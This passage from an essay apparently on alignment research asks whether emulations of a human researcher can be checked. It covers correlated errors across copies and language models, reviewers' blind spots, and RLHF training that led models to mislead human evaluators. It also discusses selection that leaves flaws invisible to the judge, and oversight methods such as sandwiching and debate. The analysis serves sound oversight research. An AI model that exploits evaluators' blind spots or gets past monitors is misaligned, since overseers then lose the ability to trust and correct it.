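For an equally accurate, independent colleague, this ratio is also 5.7, and the probability rises to 97%. For a judge who always agrees with the researcher, the top and bottom of the ratio are both 1, so the probability stays at 85%. Goldman points out that the follower doesn't have to agree every time. A follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time also adds nothing, provided the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

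When emulations agree, their agreement may count for no more than one copy's answer, even though each copy works through the problem by itself. An example in Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* suggests why. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken from its strut, and one person judges it from its head movements. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the one person says female and the millions say male, an observer should consider the two equally likely. Even if the millions have never met, anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would agree, so together they count as one person. As far as the test can show, an emulation that passes has the same method as the original.

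Both arguments have critics. David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. Barnett discusses an objection from Jennifer Lackey, who argues that someone who relies on another person's opinion can still add evidence if they first checked the answer or the source's reliability. Barnett accepts that such agreement counts as further evidence when the check could have had a different result.

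Lackey's point applies slightly to emulations, because a copy reviewing another copy's memo might catch a slip, which makes its approval some evidence that the memo is sound. But the reviewing copy would rely on the same mistaken belief about monitors. It also matches the original because the developers built it to, whereas a human follower might have considered the alternatives before choosing to trust the original. Whatever is true of experts in general, the lab learns nothing new from a second answer that was certain to match the first.

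### People and language models that fail together

The 101 independent colleagues were an idealisation too. Software engineers once had high hopes for N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, the system runs all the versions at once, and the majority output is used. It works as well as promised only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this by having students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

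Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, while the reported statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved at least two programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities.

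Supporters of the method criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions could still be better than one, though by less than if the versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisited the question with programs written by 23 AI models and found that combining versions improved reliability on average.

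Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that testing may remove one-off faults more easily than shared ones. If people working separately share this many errors, copies of one person should share more, because they also have the same training and habits.

Nobody has measured shared errors in emulated researchers, but several teams have measured them in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often,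 and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The random baseline probably exaggerates the effect, because some wrong answers are tempting enough to attract independent thinkers too. But if a lab counts votes, a shared error does as much damage whether it comes from a tempting answer or a shared habit of thought.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured shared mistakes in a way that corrects for how accurate each model is. They found the same trend in 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. Studies from 2026 give an idea of the scale:

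| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | Nine models used as a panel of judges | Worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) | Rough numerical estimates by different small models | Errors correlate at 0.59, so 30 estimates are worth 1.65. |
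| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Legal questions put to 15 models | Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. |

These are different models, often from different companies, so copies of a single emulation would probably be even more alike. The results also raise a problem for a lab that tries to add variety by emulating several researchers. If the developers start from the same language model each time, the emulations may share errors that came from that model and that the researchers don't share.

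Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another's answers, which resembles asking the original whether the emulation's memos are right. Each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right more often than a Llama model (71% to 67%), although the Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

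### When colleagues can catch the errors

A defender of emulation could reply that the researcher's colleagues already know which mistakes to look for in that person's work, and that those with different habits catch much of what the researcher misses. If the emulation makes the same mistakes, the same colleagues can catch them. A new AI system might make errors that nobody has learned to look for.

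This reply is strong because a colleague can catch errors that the researcher missed, which identical copies cannot do. Suppose a colleague reviews the schemes that the researcher has approved, objecting to 60% of the unsafe ones and, mistakenly, to 10% of the safe ones. If the colleague doesn't object to a scheme, Goldman's second ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and the chance that the scheme is safe rises from 85% to 93%, a larger increase than 101 identical copies could provide.

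The colleague must differ in the relevant respect. Someone who trained in the same group may hold the same belief about monitors, and Knight and Leveson's students made common errors despite their varied backgrounds. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers develop their software would do little to reduce shared failures, and the same may well be true of giving each copy slightly different instructions. Goel and colleagues offer some evidence that larger differences help. When they trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger model improved more where the two made less similar mistakes.

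The lab also has to consider the colleague's reasons instead of just counting votes. In the Colombian law study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. If one colleague objects to a scheme that 101 copies have approved, the lab should treat this as a disagreement between two judges and look at the argument.

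The amount of work also matters. If the copies produce a thousand researcher-years of memos in a year, and reviewing a memo takes a tenth as long as writing it, the lab would need a hundred full-time reviewers who don't share the researcher's errors. Suppose the mistaken belief leads the researcher to approve two unsafe schemes a year. The copies would approve about 2,000, and reviewers who caught 90% of those would still let 200 through. Review by colleagues that was adequate for one researcher could therefore be inadequate for the copies, even though the mistakes were of the same kind.

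Shared errors are at least easier to clean up. Once someone discovers the belief about monitors, the lab can search every memo for it and correct all the copies together. With a thousand different human researchers, it would have to look for a thousand different sets of mistakes. But by the time someone finds the error, the lab may have already acted on some of the memos.

A lab can check in advance whether its proposed reviewers differ enough from the emulation in the mistakes they make. It would give the researcher, the emulation and the reviewers questions with known answers, and count how often a reviewer makes the same mistake as the emulation. The 40-memo test doesn't measure this, because it never compares a memo with a correct answer or with anyone else's work.

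## Flaws the original cannot see

The test requires the researcher to read well, which is a different skill from writing well. Someone who would never leave a gap in their own argument can still miss one in a finished memo that reads smoothly and has a sensible-looking conclusion. A blind spot is a kind of flaw that the original doesn't notice when reading, no matter who made it.

### Two kinds of blind spot

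Suppose the researcher never thinks to ask whether a monitor keeps working when the computers running it are overloaded. The question is missing from both their memos and the emulation's, and the researcher doesn't notice the omission in either.

Suppose the researcher reads every paper before citing it, and so has never had a reason to check whether a paper contains the result they cite it for. The emulation, unlike the researcher, sometimes cites papers that don't contain the result. The researcher doesn't notice this flaw because they don't check for it when going through the pile.

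Neither flaw affects the score, but the false citations should worry a lab more. The researcher's track record limits how common the overload problem can be. Suppose the lab has built monitors based on 300 of the researcher's memos, and any monitor vulnerable to overload would have obviously failed by now. If none has failed, the lab can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the researcher's memos recommend a vulnerable monitor. An emulation that makes the same omission equally often is no worse than the researcher in this respect.

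The same 300 memos contain no false citations, but the lab can't infer from this how often the emulation produces them. The rate could be 1% of its memos or 60%. If the overload problem occurs more often in the emulation's work than in the researcher's, its rate is just as uncertain, because the test can't detect the excess.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a similar problem in mathematics, using a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct. A mathematician would have to check all 100 and might still miss the bad one. The essay argues that readers develop intuitions about which human authors are reliable. Those intuitions come from experience with particular people, but a lab could easily extend a researcher's reputation to their emulation, even though the emulation didn't write the memos that earned it.

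### A difference that takes 17,000 judgments to find

Most blind spots are partial. Suppose a subtle flaw is present in 5% of the researcher's memos and 10% of the emulation's, and the researcher notices it 30% of the time, whoever wrote the memo. They will see it in 1.5% of their own memos and 3% of the emulation's. The emulation makes the mistake twice as often, but the researcher sees a difference of only 1.5 percentage points instead of 5.

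If this is the only difference between the two authors, the researcher's best strategy is to mark a memo "not mine" when they notice the flaw and "mine" otherwise. Their distinguishing advantage is half the visible difference, or 0.0075, so they will be right 50.75% of the time. To distinguish that score from chance at the usual 95% standard, the margin of error, 1.96/(2√n), has to shrink to 0.0075, which takes about 17,000 judgments. At half an hour each, the researcher would be reading full time for about four years, and half of the memos would have to be their own. Even then, they would miss the difference about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it would take about 35,000 judgments.

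A researcher who noticed the flaw every time would need only about 1,500 judgments. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share they notice, so a researcher who noticed 30% of the flaws would need about eleven times as many.

A pass limits recognisable differences to 2d, but this limit weakens in a similar way. If the researcher recognises a property only a fraction s of the time, the visible difference is s times the real one, so the real one can be as large as 2d/s. The table gives this limit for a researcher who gets exactly half of the memos right.

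| Memos in the test | Notices every case | Notices 30% | Notices 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 points | no limit | no limit |
| 400 | 10 points | 33 points | no limit |
| 1,500 | 5 points | 17 points | no limit |
| 38,000 | 1 point | 3 points | 20 points |

For a flaw the researcher never notices, there is no limit however many memos they read.

These figures assume that the researcher is equally good at spotting the flaw in their own memos and in the emulation's. If they notice 30% of their own cases but only 15% of the emulation's, they will see the flaw in 1.5% of the memos from each. They will then see no difference, however many memos they read, even though the emulation makes the mistake twice as often.

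### How many flaws expert readers catch

The figure of 30% is realistic for expert readers. Medical journals have measured how much their reviewers miss by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee et al. put eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Hiding the authors' names made no significant difference, and neither did making reviewers sign their reports or telling them they were in a study. Smith, then editor of the *BMJ*, reported in a 1997 editorial, *Peer review*, that no reviewer found more than five of the eight and 16% found none.

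Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They were best at spotting biased randomization, which is assigning patients to treatments in a way that favours one group. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed this out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. The researchers concluded that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors related to a study's context.

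Haste doesn't seem to explain these results. The systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports average reviewing times of nearly two hours in a trial of training for *BMJ* reviewers. The researcher in the 40-memo test might spend half an hour on each memo.

An original may check work better or worse than a journal reviewer would. They know the subject intimately and care about the outcome, but they also share most or all of the emulation's assumptions. Published papers give indirect evidence of how well authors check their own work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to check 2,500 papers from leading machine-learning venues and counted an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most often in the mathematics. The authors had presumably read these papers many times before submitting them, and reviewers had read them too. The model will have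 made mistakes of its own, and many of the errors it found may be trivial, so the count shows only that authors routinely miss mistakes.

Readers may also check work less carefully when they like its conclusion. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers detected more errors in the version where it hadn't. An emulation of the researcher will tend to reach conclusions the researcher likes, so this bias could lower the share of flaws the researcher notices in its memos.

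### Experts reading AI-written proofs

The best recent evidence on experts checking research by AI systems comes from mathematics. In June 2026, for *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. About 30 specialists refereed the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written each one. Each proof had two or three referees, so each referee read about three proofs over a two-day meeting. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof needed no more than minor revisions.

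The referees repeatedly found that the systems wrote out the routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. The systems sometimes asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. With a human author, careful routine work is some evidence of care elsewhere, because the same habits usually produce both. A reader who relies on that connection when checking an AI-written proof will pay the least attention to the hardest steps, where the proof is weakest. An emulation trained on one person's record might not write like these systems, but a developer would probably build it from a similar language model.

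These referees caught the flaws, which shows that experts can do so when they have time and are asked to judge correctness, but they did not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the referee reports into a benchmark by dropping one system, whose proofs were full of errors, and then keeping only proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30. Some of the disagreements may have been over how serious a flaw was, but a lab that relied on a single reader would not learn that another expert saw the proof differently.

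An expert can also accept a proof that turns out to be wrong. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems from an earlier round of the same project. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company says it first believed its answer to the second problem was likely correct, then changed its mind after commentary from the organisers and other mathematicians.

A researcher can also find no error without having checked everything. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments, from a review project they belong to, of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. No confirmed substantive error in a main result remains in those assessments. But two reviewers of one proof, who both found no error, disagreed about whether it was ready. One asked for minor revisions, and the other thought the analysis was too compressed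 for anyone to verify independently. In the 40-memo test, both would have recorded the same thing. A lab could learn more from the researcher's reading by asking which steps they worked through and which they took on trust.

The same audit describes an objection that a reviewer had to withdraw. Software that extracted the proof's text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewer found a plausible error, but it was in a formula that wasn't in the original proof. An assistant who puts 40 memos into a uniform format could introduce or remove flaws in the same way, so someone should compare the reformatted memos with the originals.

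### When the verdict shapes the emulation

Blind spots matter more if the developers use the researcher's verdict to build the emulation. Suppose 1% of the researcher's own memos have a flaw the researcher can see, and 2% have a flaw they can't. The developers have two candidate versions of the emulation. The first has the visible flaw in 4% of its memos and the invisible one in 2%. The second has the visible flaw in 1% and the invisible one in 10%. The second does better on the test because it matches the researcher's rate of visible flaws, even though it makes almost twice as many mistakes as the first.

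Over thousands of rounds, training on the researcher's verdict removes the flaws the researcher notices and leaves the others, so the remaining flaws are increasingly ones the researcher misses. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and it makes a low rate of visible flaws weaker evidence of quality as training continues.

An emulation that learns only by predicting the researcher's record doesn't go through this filter. But if the developers discard ten versions because they fail with the researcher and keep the eleventh because it passes, they have still selected on the researcher's verdict. They could avoid this by reserving a judge whose opinion never influences training or the choice of version. Once they use that judge's verdict to make a change, they need a new judge.

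The best-known experiment on the subject is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used models much weaker than today's. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of training models on what people approve of. The researchers trained language models with rewards designed to approximate human approval, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer to a question and ten to judge each program. The evaluators approved more answers after the training, although the models were hardly any more accurate. On questions about a long text, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 43% to 59% with one reward and from 41% to 48% with another. On programming tasks it rose from 31% to 46%. The evaluators were not specialists of the kind an alignment lab would employ.

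These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The program that assigned the rewards was given none of the text. When they repeated one of the reading experiments with the full text and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

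The criticism is useful for thinking about blind spots. Training improved the answers when the source of the reward had access to the facts that made an answer right. Without that access, it could reward only how convincing an answer looked. The original likewise lacks access to the facts that would reveal a flaw in their blind spot, even if they can read the whole memo. Training on their verdict could make the emulation better at everything they can judge while leaving that flaw as common as before or making it more common.

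### Planting flaws to measure detection

A lab can run its own planted-error study on the researcher. Colleagues take 200 memos that several people have checked, insert one flaw into each of 100 and leave the rest alone. The researcher answers "Is this right?" for each memo. The untouched memos are needed because someone who objected to every memo would catch all 100 flaws.

Suppose the researcher catches 30. Their detection rate is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 21% to 40%. The lab can use this rate to correct later counts. If the researcher reads 500 of the emulation's memos and finds 15 with real flaws, the best estimate of the total number of flawed memos is 15 divided by 0.3, or 50. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate alone, the total could be from about 38 to 71.

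That correction depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble the emulation's own. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran into this difficulty when testing AI reviewers. He and the language model Claude planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI systems found nearly all the errors in the first set, so he made harder ones by deleting text as well as altering it. The best system found 71 of the final 100 and the worst found 30. All seven errors that no system found were omissions. For instance, one paper no longer stated that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

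Litvak considers a correction like the one above, but points out that it fails for errors no reviewer can find, because dividing by a detection rate of zero gives no estimate. Someone also has to think of a flaw before planting it. Colleagues who know the researcher can plant an overload problem, since they have seen humans forget such things, but they are less likely to invent the strange mistakes that only the emulation makes. The emulation's earlier work is a better source of flaws to plant. If outside reviewers find false citations in it, the lab can plant false citations in other memos and see whether the researcher notices.

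Planting errors in a paper can show what reviewers miss, but it doesn't teach them to notice it. Schroter and colleagues found that training had only small effects on the number of errors reviewers caught. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* describes an earlier training package whose marginal benefit disappeared within six months. Telling readers exactly where to look may work better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used an online checklist to assess 119 manuscripts. They classified an average of 6.39 out of nine aspects of the reporting correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. But a checklist can only cover problems that someone has already recognised, such as false citations.

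### Readers with other habits

If the original misses 70% of the instances of a certain flaw, another reader might catch some of them. Five reviewers who each catch 30% of the instances will together find 83% if what each one catches is independent of the others, but only 30% if they all catch the same ones. The lab therefore needs reviewers who miss different instances, for the same reason it needs colleagues who don't share the researcher's beliefs.

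Litvak found no additional errors by running the same model three times, but pooling all the systems raised the total from 71 to 93. A commercial tool called Refine.ink found only 57 errors by itself, fewer than several ordinary models, yet it found more of the errors the best model missed than any other system did. A lab that picked reviewers by their individual scores would not have chosen it. However, Litvak didn't check whether the systems' other objections were valid, and pooling reviewers also pools their false alarms, which someone has to work through.

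Mathematicians have reported a similar benefit from a different kind of checker. OSVerify is an AI system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 of the company's preprints. In a number-theory paper, it found an error after three other AI systems had found none in 12 rounds of review. Liu belongs to the group that built OSVerify, so independent comparisons would be useful.

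The lab could ask an AI reviewer whether each memo is right, but the reviewer might miss flaws. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) tried roughly this with flawed results in economics. The models were excellent at following an objection once a human had pointed it out, but they did not decide on their own that the results were wrong. They helped much more with checking a suspected flaw than with finding one. The models in that study predate the strongest systems of late 2026, which may do better.

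Different readers thus help with both kinds of blind spot, including flaws that only the emulation has. They cannot help with flaws they all miss, and the lab cannot count those directly. But it can track how the number of flaws found grows as it adds reviewers. If the fifth reviewer still finds many flaws that the first four missed, more almost certainly remain.

### Proofs that a computer checks

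For mathematical work, a lab doesn't have to rely on a reader to check each step. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in a form that a small, trusted program can verify. The program checks every step, including those a reader might skip because they are tired or the conclusion seems right. A sign error in a derivation, which a human could read past a dozen times, will stop the proof from going through.

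Lean verifies a statement as written in Lean, given its definitions, its axioms and any results it imports. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a person still has to decide whether that statement means what the published theorem says. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. According to Liu, critics questioned whether the formal statement accurately expressed the informal one.

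The same difficulty would come up in an alignment lab. Suppose the emulation proves in Lean that a system with no information about a monitor cannot evade it, then uses the valid proof in a memo approving a monitoring scheme. The theorem doesn't apply, because the real system can work out from its surroundings that a monitor exists. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the real system. If the researcher has a blind spot about that assumption, they will approve the memo, perhaps with more confidence because a computer has checked the proof.

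Formal checking still lets the researcher and any outside reviewer concentrate on the definitions, the assumptions and the final statement instead of following every line of a long argument. How much this helps depends on how much of a memo is mathematics. An argument that an experiment measured the right thing, or that a risk is small enough to accept, may contain nothing Lean could check.

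## Problems beyond the original's competence

A lab that had paid for an emulation would also want it to work on questions the researcher has never managed to answer, such as how to tell whether a very capable AI system is hiding its goals. The 40-memo test can't cover those questions, because half the memos have to be the researcher's own finished answers and the researcher has none to supply.

### The missing comparison answer

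The lab might give the emulation such a question, run it for the equivalent of ten years and get back a 60-page memo. The researcher wouldn't have written that memo today, because they don't know the answer. A copy faithful to the researcher as they are now would hand in a page on what it had tried and where it got stuck. "Indistinguishable" is a useful term here only if it means that the memo matches what the researcher would have written after ten more years of work.

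Nobody can observe what the researcher would have written after ten years unless the researcher spends the ten years, and by then the lab would have the researcher's own answer. There may also be no single memo to match. A colleague's chance remark in the second year, or an experiment that fails for a trivial reason, could send the same person in quite different directions. The fair comparison is therefore with the whole range of memos the researcher might have written, and the lab has no samples from that range. It has one memo from the emulation, and the emulation may have drifted during such a long run.

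To approximate a problem beyond the researcher's competence, a lab could use one the researcher has already solved. If the researcher worked on it from 2022 to 2025, developers could train an emulation only on the record up to 2022, let it work for the equivalent of three years, and compare its answer with the researcher's. The underlying language model would also have to predate the result, or it might recall the answer. Even then, each problem gives only one comparison, and every solved problem turned out to be within the researcher's competence.

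### Speed or plausibility

The lab therefore seems to face a dilemma. On problems within the researcher's competence, a pass is informative, but the emulation mainly saves time, since the researcher would have solved them eventually. On problems beyond that competence, the emulation could produce something new, but the researcher can judge only whether the memo sounds like them and seems reasonable, and a wrong memo can be very plausible.

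Speed matters more than the dilemma suggests. A problem that would take the researcher 200 years is in practice out of their reach, even if they could follow every step of the solution. A hundred fast copies could do that much work in months, but someone still has to check the result. If reading takes a tenth as long as writing, the researcher would need 20 years to go through it. In practice they would read parts of it and again judge the rest by how plausible it seemed.

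The researcher's competence can also grow. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, suggests training an AI system to imitate a person who has help from another AI system. A researcher with a good assistant could answer harder questions, and a new emulation could copy the pair of them. The emulation's answers could then be compared with the pair's on some problems that the researcher could not solve alone. But whether the pair's answers were right would depend partly on the assistant, whose work the researcher might not be able to check.

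The dilemma leaves out an important class of answers, those the researcher could never have found but can recognise as right. In these cases, the lab gets a new answer that the researcher can properly judge. What an emulation can safely add therefore depends less on what the researcher could have produced than on what someone can check.

### When checking is easier than finding

Most people would have to try one divisor after another to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a single multiplication. Nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer, though multiplying remains easy at that size.

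The main reply to the dilemma is that a lot of research is easier to check than to produce. A mathematician might need only a week to follow a proof that took someone else years to find. Similarly, an emulation might claim that a monitor has a flaw and attach a program meant to exploit it. The researcher might never have thought of that attack, but they can run the program to see whether it works, without needing any work of their own to compare it with.

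An emulation's memo is much easier to check when it rejects the monitor than when it approves it, although a mistaken approval would usually do the lab more harm. One example is enough to show that some attack gets past the monitor. An approval claims that no attack will, including attacks nobody has thought of, so the researcher has nothing to run. To check it, they would have to search for an attack themselves, which is the original problem.

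Other kinds of alignment work vary in the same way.

| Work | What can check it | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof-checking program | Whether the formal statement means what the memo claims |
| Experiment with a fixed measure | Repeating it on new data | Whether the measure captures what the lab cares about |
| Attack on a monitor | Running the attack | Whether the test setup resembles real use |
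| Approval of a monitor | Other people's attempts to break it | Whether they tried the attacks that matter |
| Choice of research direction | Results, years later | Whether another direction would have done better |
| Conceptual argument | A counterexample, if anyone finds one | Whether the definitions fit the problem |

When a task has a fixed measure of success, researchers can judge an AI's work without asking whether a particular person would have done the same. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several evaluations in which AI agents beat human experts at automatically scored tasks, including using weaker models to train stronger ones.

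A research direction has no such score. If the emulation recommends spending five years on one approach to detecting hidden goals, the results will come in slowly and depend on who did the work. The lab will never see what the rejected approach would have produced. A conceptual argument can be valid at every step but depend on a definition of "goal" that leaves out the dangerous cases. The lab has to evaluate work like this mostly by somebody's judgment, so it relies most on the original's verdict when that verdict is hardest to confirm.

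### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of results from an unnamed internal model, with Lean proofs for many of them. Mathematicians then had to judge hundreds of answers to questions they hadn't been able to settle themselves. They were in much the same position as a researcher reading an emulation's answer to an open problem, although the model doesn't emulate anyone.

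OpenAI's release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof. OpenAI has acknowledged that proofs without a formal check may contain errors, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times).

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae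 also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones.

Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proofs match the original problems. They were less concerned about one of the most striking results, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region where mathematicians had never excluded them. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

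A proof can also be right in Lean while the paper describes something else. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true may not be reading the argument the computer checked. An alignment lab in that position would know that a result holds without knowing which of its assumptions matter.

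Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who calls the zeta result one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the full Riemann hypothesis. A specialist who saw the claim without its Lean proof would have had good reason to doubt it. If a lab accepts an emulation's answers only when the original researcher finds them plausible, it will tend to reject the most surprising correct ones.

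Mathematicians have to check manuscripts without a formal proof by reading them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Experts normally use poor writing as a quick sign of poor mathematics, but it is hard to know how well that works on a model that can prove difficult theorems and explain them badly.

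One paper can also depend on another. The claimed proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions is 62 pages long, but it relies on two other unconfirmed results in the same release. An emulation that worked alone for years would presumably build on its own earlier results, so checking its latest memo could mean checking everything before it.

The lab shouldn't assume that the unchecked results are as reliable as the checked ones. Results that were easy to formalise may have been formalised first, and an attempt at formalisation can fail because the proof is wrong. Having people work through a random sample of the unchecked proofs completely would give a better estimate of their reliability, but it wouldn't show how many problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland has asked it to publish the failures as well.

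### When authors judged AI agents on their own questions

Kirgis and colleagues supplied the missing comparison answer for research that has no formal check. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. The researchers gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and the papers' authors reviewed what it wrote.

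The questions contained no hints about promising approaches, and the agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of model usage, computing time for experiments and access to the web. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), one agent's paper got a 2 and the other's got a 1. The reviewers rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

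The agents could do the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and debugged their own computing environments. But the reviewers objected to poorly justified data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" when an agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would.

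Both authors noted that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. Judging only a page of initial ideas, they might have taken the agents for competent colleagues. The agents' work differed later, when they dropped good ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five hours. A test based on short memos would miss this kind of failure, even on questions the original knows well.

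The agents' AI reviewers are also relevant to the claim that checking is easier. In 15 rounds of revision, they never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the criticisms the human authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues see signs here that AI systems can judge research better than they can produce it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

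Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were reviewing an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach, although the researchers describe the quality as unambiguously poor. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. A bigger limitation for the lab is that the reviewers had spent months answering the same questions. They could see what the agents should have done because they had done it themselves, an advantage the original doesn't have on an unsolved problem.

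### Weaker judges and stronger systems

To study how a weaker judge can assess a stronger system, alignment researchers have deliberately created that gap in experiments. In "sandwiching", a term from a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than both about the question then score the answers. In an early example, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who could chat with an unreliable model answered test questions better than either the model or people working alone.

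Debate is a more structured version in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. It is meant to help with claims that have no single example to check, because the opponent has a reason to look for the attack that would refute an approval. The judge then has to assess only that attack.

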